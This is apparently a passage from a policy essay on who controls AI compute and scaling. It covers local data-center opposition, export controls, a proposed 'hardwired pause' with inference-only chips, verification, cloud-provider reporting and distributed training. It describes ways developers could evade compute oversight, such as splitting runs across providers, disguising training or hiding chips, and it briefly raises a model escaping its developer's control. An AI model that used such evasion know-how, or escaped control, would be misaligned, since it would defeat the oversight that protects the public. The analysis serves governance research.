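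Utility law can apply to those private data centers. Railroads must carry chlorine, but federal rules limit which tank cars they can use and how fast the trains can go. Similarly, a legislature could require cloud companies to serve everyone but forbid them to run training above a certain size unless the developer had a license. This should be a ban rather than a right to refuse, because a developer refused by one company would try another. The ban would also have to cover the companies' own training, or Google could do training runs for DeepMind that it was not allowed to do for Anthropic.

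AI law could also borrow from utility regulation the certificate of public need, which many American states require before a company builds a power plant. If data centers needed one, regulators could limit the total amount of compute. But this is a crude way to limit scaling, because it would also restrict chips used to choose advertisements, answer patients' questions and test models for safety. Regulators who wanted to slow the development of only the most capable models would do better to limit what companies use the chips for.

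A commons could limit itself with a rule like Törbel's on winter hay. Its members might agree that none of them may use more computing time to make models more capable than they use to test them and make them safer. This would tie the risky activity to something the members can measure, though they would have to guard against capabilities research labeled as safety work. The rule wouldn't cap total computing time, because a member could do more of both. It also gives outsiders no say, so a government that supplied the chips might insist that the charter include a fixed limit, which the members could tighten but not relax.

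Graduated sanctions would be hard to apply to such a limit. They suit offenses that a community can survive several times, such as a farmer taking more than his share of water. The universities could suspend a member that trained a forbidden model, but if the member had already published the weights, the suspension would come too late.

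## Decisions by host communities, states and treaties

A government can stop a data center or a training run without owning any part of it. Its claim to do so may rest on jurisdiction, its legal power over the people and land within its borders, or on exposure, the harm its people would suffer if something went wrong. The two usually go together, because the people who hear a data center's cooling fans mostly live in the town that zoned the land. But when harm crosses a border, a government can have exposure without jurisdiction. Colossus 2, Elon Musk's second large data center in Memphis, draws power from gas turbines. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that these turbines released thousands of tons of pollutants into predominantly Black communities in Mississippi. Mississippi's officials can regulate turbines in their own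 state, but they have no authority over a data center in Tennessee.

The gap would be much wider with a dangerous AI model, which could harm people in every country while only one or two countries had jurisdiction over the company that trained it and the machines it ran on.

### What a town can refuse

A data center needs land, water and electricity. An American town or county usually controls zoning, which sets what people may build on a piece of land, and often controls the water supply. It has much less say over electricity, because utilities, grid operators and state regulators decide who may connect to the grid. Local powers come from the state, whose legislature can narrow them or take them away.

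Local opponents have used these powers often. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at $156 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion. These totals include delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, so they overstate how much capacity opponents have prevented.

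A community's refusal may not last if the developer sues. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,000 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan, voted 4 to 1 against rezoning farmland for a huge data center, which turned out to be for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled a few weeks later, letting the project go ahead in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for fire services, farmland and other local purposes. Hill County, Texas, similarly rescinded a one-year ban on data centers in its rural areas after a developer sued.

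TechRadar points out that these lawsuits mostly challenge local leaders' powers, so they may not work as well against a state. In 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas held up around 1,800 planned data centers until the state had audited their effects on communities, water and the grid. The state stopped approving grid connections, though news reports often called this a construction pause. In November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on data center construction.

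On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that all but one went in favor of restrictions. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Counts differ by source, and a consultancy cited in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counted 44 restrictive measures.

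The measures differ in scope. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centers, while four others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts.

The 25-megawatt limit comes closest to a limit on scaling. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 25 megawatts can run about 18,000 of them. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second each, those chips would need more than two years to match the training compute of Grok 4. The limit therefore makes it impractical to train a frontier model in Defiance, Ohio, with today's chips, but it does not apply in the next county.

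### What local refusals decide

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the resistance is healthy. She argues that Americans have had little influence over how companies train AI or which products they release, and that challenging a data center is one of the few forms of leverage they have. She adds that delay makes developers explain who will use a facility and whether demand will last. China's local governments, which subsidize data centers generously, have often failed to ask these questions. Slower adoption also gives workers and institutions more time to adapt.

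The November votes support her point about leverage. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures, and that 77% of voters sided against data center development. Technology companies and their allies lost nearly everywhere, although the campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that they outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

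One objection to relying on host communities is that companies can build data centers elsewhere. A financial model by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment suggests that they have strong reasons to do so. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value, which is more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates top their ranking of places to build, but if every American project took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If a company builds in Abu Dhabi instead of Ohio, Ohio voters lose what little influence they would have had over the data center.

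Ohio also shows how little the local measures constrain the largest projects. In August OpenAI said it had secured 8 gigawatts of capacity at a campus there, which a partnership with the US Department of Energy is developing. That is 320 times the power that Defiance allows. UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes* cites a CNBC estimate that the campus may cost more than $500 billion. Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, supports a "conditional moratorium" under which companies would have to pay all their utility costs and hire only union labor, but neither condition would limit what a developer could train.

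World compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so each year owners add about 2.3 times what they already have. If local opponents stopped a quarter of these additions and nobody built them elsewhere, growth would slow to roughly 2.7-fold a year. The world would then take about three years and seven months to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in three years. That delay is comparable to some of the deliberate slowdowns people have proposed, but it would hold up hospitals as well as frontier labs. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy would also expect much of the construction to move elsewhere.

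It is also unclear what the voters wanted to decide. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that they want a pause on AI itself. He founded a nonprofit that warns of AI's dangers, so he has a reason to read the result this way, but polls give his interpretation some support. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites one in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The journalist Jasmine Sun, a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, describes anger at data centers and fear of misaligned AI as separate movements that collided over the summer. But when Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter knocked on doors in northern Florida, people mostly brought up utility bills and data centers. Voters in Piqua could vote to keep a data center out, but the ballot gave them no way to accept the building while opposing the next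 AI model.

Local people have a strong claim to decide about the harms they are more exposed to. The residents of Piqua would hear the generators and might pay more for electricity, so they should have more say about a data center there than people in Boston. But if a model trained in Piqua escaped its developer's control, Boston would be in as much danger as Piqua. The same reasoning applies to towns that approve data centers. Harwood's voters can accept noise for themselves, but they cannot accept the risks of a frontier model on behalf of everyone else. Krueger himself concludes that a moratorium on data centers is not enough.

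### States that host the machines

A national government can do much more than a town because it can regulate training anywhere in the country. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy want democracies to have this power, so they want them to host as much of the world's AI infrastructure as possible. They argue that host countries will shape who controls AI, what values it has and how people use it. An authoritarian government in the lead could use AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad. It would also be more likely to hide failures, which raises the risk of a catastrophic accident. They don't believe even the United States can build enough alone, so they propose a coalition of democracies that would pool their sites, power, capital and supply chains.

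Most coalition members would contribute little computing power. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less than the cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large concentrations of AI chips in operation. Catching up would be expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at nearly $40 billion and projects that single frontier training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Italians, for example, would depend on decisions made in Washington unless the coalition gave its members votes on large training runs, perhaps in return for the land, power and parts they supplied.

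The Carnegie argument consists of a prediction about which governments will have power over AI and a claim that democracies would use that power better. Neither point shows that hosting data centers gives a government the right to decide for other countries. If hosting did give that right, the rulers of the UAE could acquire it by issuing building permits quickly.

A democratic host state has a better claim than a company to decide for its own citizens, but not for people abroad. In June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline three days after releasing it because the US Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to the model. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that the restriction came in a private letter, parts of which remain unpublished, and that it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The department may have had good reasons, but a doctor in Kenya who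 had just begun to use the model had no vote in the United States and could not read those reasons.

American export controls on chips go further, because they limit how far another country can scale. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent*, concern over scaling laws led the Biden administration to tighten the controls on China. The United States could do this because American companies design most of the chips, not because the chips are located there.

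A state that stops a dangerous training run has a defense that a state allowing one lacks, because only allowing the run exposes everyone in other countries to a new danger. International law already recognizes a similar principle for pollution. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State, and a tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let people use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another. By the same reasoning, the United States has a good claim to forbid a reckless training run in Indiana, but a poor claim to approve one on behalf of people in other countries.

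This defense has two problems. When a government stops a run, people abroad may lose something, such as a medicine that the new model would have helped to find. And a government that holds back foreign developers while its own race ahead is not protecting foreigners from AI. The Trail Smelter ruling doesn't justify export controls, though they may be a sensible way to keep a lead.

### The Baruch Plan and a joint laboratory

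One way to control a worldwide danger is to put the technology behind it under international ownership. The best-known attempt was the Baruch Plan of June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest.

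The idea came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had produced for the US government that spring. The report favored international ownership mainly because it would make cheating easy to recognize. An inspector at a national uranium plant has to work out what the government intends to do with the uranium, which might fuel a power station today and a bomb next year. If only the international authority may run such plants, an inspector who finds any other plant has found a violation, whatever its owner says it is for.

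Baruch added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before it accepted any such system, because the American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspection while only the United States had the bomb. The commission approved the plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement the plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

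China could raise a similar objection now. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who has worked on plans for a pause, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. That makes a pause easier to check, but a pause would also keep China behind the United States. China might reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to American models.

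In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an AI version of Baruch's authority, a laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium that several states would run together. Only the consortium would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce the ban on everyone else.

A single laboratory would end the race between developers, but it would carry the dangers of a monopoly. Most of the protection would come from the ban, which the member states could enforce without building a laboratory. The laboratory would add a careful way to continue scaling, and might persuade states to join by sharing the benefits. Its members would still have to vote on how far to scale, and Indonesia's influence would depend entirely on the voting rules.

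### The hardwired pause

A working paper from early October 2026, by more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada, takes a different approach. It leaves chips in the hands of their owners but changes what the chips can do. The authors call it a "hardwired pause" and think it could stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Krueger is one of them, and three others set out the plan in a newspaper essay (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*). It has four parts:

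1. Governments halt the production of chips that can train frontier models.
2. They find and register the existing ones, and check that nobody uses them for such training.
3. Manufacturers switch to inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are of no practical use for training new ones.
4. As these become plentiful, the old chips go out of service.

An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs to adjust a model's weights, which inference leaves unchanged. In one version, the manufacturer builds an approved model's weights into the circuits, so the chip can't run anything else. Such chips already exist, but few customers want one while a better model comes out every few months, a drawback that a pause would remove.

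The plan resembles Acheson and Lilienthal's in what inspectors would have to prove. Today an inspector who finds 100,000 AI chips has to establish what they are being used for. Once the old chips have gone out of service, possessing 100,000 training-capable chips would itself be a violation.

A government's power to limit AI chips depends on how few companies can make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it relies on a single German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Later stages of production have bottlenecks too. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites evidence that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and about 90% of the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. They used only about 12% of the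 production of advanced processor dies. A government that wanted to limit AI chips without harming the makers of phones and laptops would therefore do better to start with packaging and memory.

Existing chips are harder to govern because the world already has so many. Krueger reports that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of them. Fithian explains that companies record chip purchases for their taxes, and that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Chips scattered among many hiding places would be much less useful for training, because every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains.

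Even so, 0.1% of a very large number is not nothing. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the missing thousandth would have been about 20,000. If somebody gathered them all in one place and kept them running for ten years, they would perform

20,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP,

about five times the training compute of Grok 4. The stock has grown since then, which makes the figure larger. One evader probably couldn't assemble every hidden chip or keep them all working for so long. But the calculation shows that a long pause gives cheats plenty of time.

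Better algorithms would help them as well. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every two years during the pause. After ten years, a training run that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 3,000. Eichengreen and colleagues accept this point and say that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

The plan would stop only part of scaling, because a company could still run existing models on more chips and let them reason for longer. Criminals could also keep using existing models for cyberattacks, except where the new chips blocked unapproved models. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues that the chips would at least prevent recursive self-improvement through training, because a model couldn't train its successor on them any more than a person could.

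Stopping new models would protect the companies that have the best ones now. The three authors concede in the English version of the essay, published by Mint, that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulation stopped them from exploiting their position. They would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips openly for declared purposes. Some international body would therefore still have to decide which training was acceptable.

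### Checking that the other side has stopped

On September 8, 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, dismissed the idea of a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, an American think tank that quotes him, wants the administration to discuss the pace of AI development with Beijing anyway, starting with an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. The paper on the hardwired pause covers only the case in which each government would like to stop, provided it can confirm that the other has stopped too. It doesn't assume that the two governments trust each other.

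*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a possible treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the FLOP used in training runs, track AI chips and verify their use. The treaty would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research on better training algorithms does both, since it lets a smaller, less visible cluster achieve the same result. Existing AI applications would remain available.

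Some proposals would build the verification into the chips. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed tamper-resistant chips that guarantee compliance with rules that several governments have agreed on, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Anyone could inspect the design, and only a joint procedure could change the rules. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block would check separately for an up-to-date authorization, so an attacker couldn't unlock the chip by defeating just one.

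Suppose, for example, that every new AI chip needs a new license each month to keep running, and that the US and Chinese governments must both sign it. SpaceX would still own the chips in its data center and Anthropic could still rent them, but either government could shut the chips down by not signing. If one signature were enough, neither government could stop anything the other wanted. But requiring both gives each government a veto over the other's industry, which neither is likely to accept until it trusts the system completely. The license also wouldn't help with the millions of chips already in use, which can run without one.

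AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for new hardware to slow AI development. Under "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier AI companies and read-only access to their internal messages and work logs. An inspector who reads researchers' messages every day has a good chance of noticing a secret training run that employs hundreds of people, but would also see a rival country's trade secrets and some of its weaknesses. Inspectors at known companies would miss an undeclared laboratory, so they would also need a chip census.

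Inspection only has to catch cheating early enough for others to respond. For this reason, negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen the country's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. *AI breakout time* applies the idea to AI and argues for a low limit on capabilities, because existing models already help researchers build the next ones. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability therefore takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. If governments let everyone advance to 80% and then stop, a cheat has only a short distance left to cover, and has better models to help.

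Any such limit becomes unenforceable if it is set too low. *Is a pause enforceable?*, the introduction to a review of eight proposals, suggests that every policy may have a "breakdown point", a training run so small that no government could reliably find it. A treaty therefore works best while dangerous models still need huge clusters.

The strongest doubts about a treaty are political. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, thinks one has no realistic chance because two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he says he expects the two presidents to negotiate only after an AI disaster that kills many people. He also thinks that with today's verification technology, neither side could be confident that the other had stopped. Fithian agrees that the tools are still being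 developed, but argues that they don't need to be perfect, because cheating on a scale that advances the frontier is so hard to hide.

If Harris is right about the timing, it makes sense to develop verification tools before the disaster. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose this in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, though they aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the harms. They want the United States to speed up work on verification and prepare the diplomacy now, but they consider broad bans on data centers poorly reasoned. The tools would cost little if the danger turned out to be small, and a government that lacked them in an emergency could not do a year of research overnight.

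### Who could end a pause

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training and can check that both have done so. In Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), Dean Ball asks supporters of a pause what would have to be true before training could resume, and who would decide whether it was. One government might think that alignment research had succeeded while the other did not. The more cautious government can extend the pause indefinitely if both must agree to restart, but the less cautious one can end it if either may restart alone. A panel of scientists could advise them, but each government would want to appoint its own members.

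Ball also asks whether the two, to keep AI from moving elsewhere, would have to stop American investors from funding chip factories and laboratories in third countries, and even revoke researchers' passports so that they couldn't leave to work there. These would be serious restrictions on people who haven't harmed anyone. The hardwired pause would need fewer of them, because researchers who move to a country like Singapore can take their knowledge but not the ASML machines used to make advanced chips.

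The United States and China have a little over a fifth of the world's people, and people in China don't elect their government. Everyone else would live with whatever the two governments decided. People elsewhere would have little reason to complain that the pause endangered them, although some might wait longer for a cure. They would have a much stronger case for a say in ending the pause, because restarting would expose the whole world to the risk again. A treaty could therefore let two governments stop training but require the consent of many more before anyone resumed it.

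## Whether holding compute gives control over scaling

People who defend the owners of compute and people who would give the decision to a public body both assume that whoever holds the chips can decide how far AI is scaled. If they are wrong, it matters much less who should hold the chips, because neither an owner nor a government that took over the data centers could enforce the decision they had a right to make.

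### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Tim Hwang drew attention to the role of chips in AI policy in 2018, and Sastry and colleagues first stated this assumption in full in 2024. They compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and ask how easily an outsider can detect, withhold and measure each one. They rate compute high on all three and algorithms low on detection and withholding.

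A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, and satellites can easily detect the building that houses it. Satellite images don't show what the chips are doing, so an inspector needs information from whoever operates them. A government could also put a data center underground, though as of 2024 nobody had shown that this worked for an AI supercomputer.

The operator of a computing cluster can withhold compute even from intruders. A hacker may get in for a while, but the operator can cut off access once somebody notices. Ideas are harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Compute is also easier to monitor, because an inspector can count a company's chips but has no way to count its researchers' good ideas.

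These advantages go to whoever operates the machines, who may not hold title to them.

### What a cloud company can see and do

Most developers without their own data centers rent from a company that could, in principle, monitor them and cut them off. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose making this oversight an official duty. Airlines already check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks similarly screen customers and payments. Under the proposal, compute providers would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, check what developers tell the regulator, and refuse service to those who break the rules.

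The provider already has much of the necessary information, because it has to send bills. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The customer can perform up to

50,000 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP,

which is enough to pass California's threshold. The provider can work this out from the invoice, without looking at any of the customer's code.

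It can probably also tell training from inference, because training keeps the network between the chips extremely busy. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) adds that a data center's power use swings quickly during training and is steadier during inference.

A compute provider can't see which data a customer's model is learning from, or whether the customer has tested it for dangerous abilities, unless the customer opens up its code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. They also consider it an unsolved problem that developers could try to disguise training as some other kind of work.

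A simpler way for a developer to avoid reporting would be to split the run among providers. If three providers each host a third of it, each sees only about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is below a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Detecting the full run requires adding up their records. Rival cloud companies are unlikely to share their customer lists with each other, but a regulator could combine the records.

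Sastry and colleagues would rather not let cloud companies decide when to cut a customer off, because the companies earn more by continuing to provide access. They prefer rules set by law, with the companies supplying the technical means. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI each belong to the same group as their compute provider, so the provider would be reporting on itself. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want reporting duties to cover a company's own use of its compute.

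Very little of this is law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told the Commerce Department to make American providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, and no final rule seems to have followed. A California bill, SB 1047, would have made operators of large clusters check who was renting them and keep the ability to shut off a customer's computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

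The EU's AI Act and California's later law, SB 53, impose duties on the developer, not the company that rents out the chips. Cloud providers have general obligations, such as refusing customers under American sanctions and reporting child sexual abuse material they find. But a provider that wants to stop a reckless training run today has to rely mainly on its contract with the customer.

### What Microsoft can demand of OpenAI

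Of the contracts between compute providers and AI developers, Microsoft's with OpenAI seems the most likely to give the provider a say over scaling. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 and held 24% of it in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The companies have published summaries of their agreement, but not the agreement itself. The table compares the terms Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 with those OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026, which Microsoft also published that month.

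| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where OpenAI gets compute | Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal; OpenAI commits to another $250 billion of its cloud services | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
| Where OpenAI sells access to its models | Mostly through Microsoft's cloud | Any cloud, though products normally reach Microsoft's first |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models | Through 2032, exclusive until OpenAI reaches AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
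| Limits on training | A compute threshold for certain models that Microsoft builds | None listed |
| Limits on release | OpenAI may publish the weights of models that meet capability criteria | None listed |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do. Under the October version of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, a panel of experts had to confirm any OpenAI claim that it had built AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the deal no longer includes the AGI clause.

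The only limit on training compute mentioned in the published October terms was one that OpenAI, the developer, placed on Microsoft, which owned the data centers. It applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, and it was set far above the largest systems of the time.

The condition on publishing weights comes closer to a provider's veto. It implies that Microsoft had some influence over which models OpenAI could give away, probably because free copies would have made an exclusive license less valuable. The condition isn't in the April summary, and outsiders can't tell whether it still applies.

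The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) lets a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit halt a release but gives Microsoft no such power.

The full agreement may contain terms that the summaries leave out, such as the right cloud providers ordinarily have to suspend a customer who breaks the law or endangers their network. But Microsoft doesn't claim to run OpenAI. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) records its stake by the equity method, which accountants use when an investor can influence a company but doesn't control it.

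Microsoft would also risk a lot of revenue by using whatever leverage it has over OpenAI. It earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September 2026, nearly 11% of its sales. OpenAI already rents from Oracle and CoreWeave too and could move its next training run to either one, so Microsoft is unlikely to tell it to stop scaling.

This is a single contract, and SpaceX may have obtained stricter terms from Anthropic. Still, it suggests that a provider doesn't get a say over training or release just by owning the machines. It would have to negotiate for one, while competing with other providers that may not ask for it.

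### The same chips do more each year

Suppose the law, unlike the contract, capped every training run at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for two years. Researchers would keep finding more efficient algorithms. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the cap after two years would achieve what would have taken 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the start, which is more than Grok 4 used. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the run would achieve what would have taken 36 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

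Estimates of the real rate vary a lot. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that training an image-recognition network to a fixed accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, or about 1.7 times less each year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year.

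| Estimate | Gain per year | Value of the same compute after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 16 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 28 times |

A sixfold gain would be slightly above the highest estimate in this table. None of these estimates covers models from 2026, and the rate may have risen now that AI does much of the coding in AI research. The sudden improvement in OpenAI's published losses this year would fit a faster rate, but we can't tell from losses alone how much of it came from better algorithms and how much from more compute.

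The estimates differ partly because some are based on image recognition and others on text prediction, and some leave out the gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. They also depend on the method used. Ho and colleagues fitted equations to the published results of many models, so they had to separate the effect of algorithms from that of size and data statistically.

Gundlach and colleagues took a more direct approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed important inventions made between 2012 and 2023 from small models, one at a time, and measured how much efficiency was lost. Together with other inventions from the literature, these explained less than a hundredfold gain, whereas the earlier work implied about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of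 compute. So there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the same invention may save a frontier developer a lot of compute and a university hardly any.

A cap is therefore somewhat stronger than the simple multiplication implies, because developers limited to smaller training runs would miss the gains that appear only in larger ones. Developers also need compute to test new ideas, so a cap that covered research as well as the final training run would slow the discovery of better algorithms.

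Even at the full rate, a cap buys considerable time. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If efficiency triples as well, developers without a cap gain 15-fold a year in total, while developers under the cap gain only threefold. To get as far as they would otherwise have got in two years, they need

2 × ln 15 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.9 years.

If efficiency grows sixfold, they need about 3.8 years.

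Sastry and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress weakens control through compute, but they distinguish the best models from models of a fixed ability. Whoever has the most chips can use the new algorithms too, and will usually stay ahead. So control over compute can still give control over the best models for as long as scaling works, even while models as good as last year's become cheap enough for almost anyone to train.

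How reassuring this is depends on the danger. If people mainly fear an AI that no one can match, it matters who has the most capable model. But a model that can help somebody design a virus is no less dangerous because a better one exists elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use the compute that can be governed to build defenses against harmful uses of the rest. This would work better for finding security flaws in software than for stopping an epidemic.

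### Training across scattered sites

Control through compute also depends on frontier training needing a single very large cluster. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that better methods of communication between computers might remove that need, and researchers have since made real progress on such methods.

In conventional training, the chips exchange updates at every step. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an alternative called DiLoCo in 2023. Several sites start with identical copies of a model, and each trains its copy separately for, say, 500 steps on its own share of the data. The sites then share the changes in their weights, combine them into one new model, and repeat the process from there. With eight sites, the researchers produced a model as good as a conventionally trained one while using about 500 times less communication. Their models had at most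 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

An invented example shows why exchanging data less often helps so much. A model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange that much data after every step, the chips are idle about 99% of the time. If the sites exchange it every 500 steps, the chips compute for 83 minutes and are then idle for 19, so they are busy about four-fifths of the time. Compressing the updates shortens the wait further.

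In March 2026 a project called Templar trained a model of this size over ordinary internet connections. Observer reports that more than 70 independent contributors supplied the hardware, with no central cluster, and that training continued as people joined and left. On a standard set of benchmarks, the model scored close to Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained conventionally. The article's author works on distributed training and has a reason to be enthusiastic, but the weights of such models are public, so skeptics can test them.

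The comparison is good evidence that scattering the chips does little harm to a model's quality. But Llama 2 70B came out in July 2023. Meta trained it on two trillion tokens, so by the usual formula it took

6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

Grok 4 took about 600 times as much compute as training runs scattered across volunteers' computers. If scattered runs grew fivefold a year, as frontier runs have, they would need four years to reach Grok 4's compute, and by then frontier runs would use about 600 times as much as Grok 4 did. Volunteers could catch up only if their runs grew faster than those of the largest companies in the world, or if someone stopped those companies from scaling.

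A long international pause would do the second, and distributed training matters most in that case. One reason for confidence in such a pause was that chips scattered among many hiding places can't easily work together. That reason gets weaker if the chips only have to exchange results every hour or so. Anyone cheating would still need to obtain and power tens of thousands of chips secretly, but the chips wouldn't all have to be in one place.

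Large developers can use similar methods openly. Observer points out that single sites are running out of power and space, and that Nvidia has sold equipment for linking distant data centers since 2025. A developer that can spread a training run over five sites depends less on any one town or landlord, but a national regulator loses less control than they do, because it can still find all five sites and send each the same order.

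### Models that are already trained

Control over compute is weakest once a model's weights are public. Meta used more than 16,000 chips to train Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, but Observer notes that a single server with eight chips can run it comfortably. A regulator that monitors only large clusters won't notice that server. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 405 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop's drive.

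Holders of large clusters still have some control over how widely people use such a model. One server can answer only a limited number of requests, enough for a criminal who wants advice but far too few for a company that wants to replace 10,000 employees.

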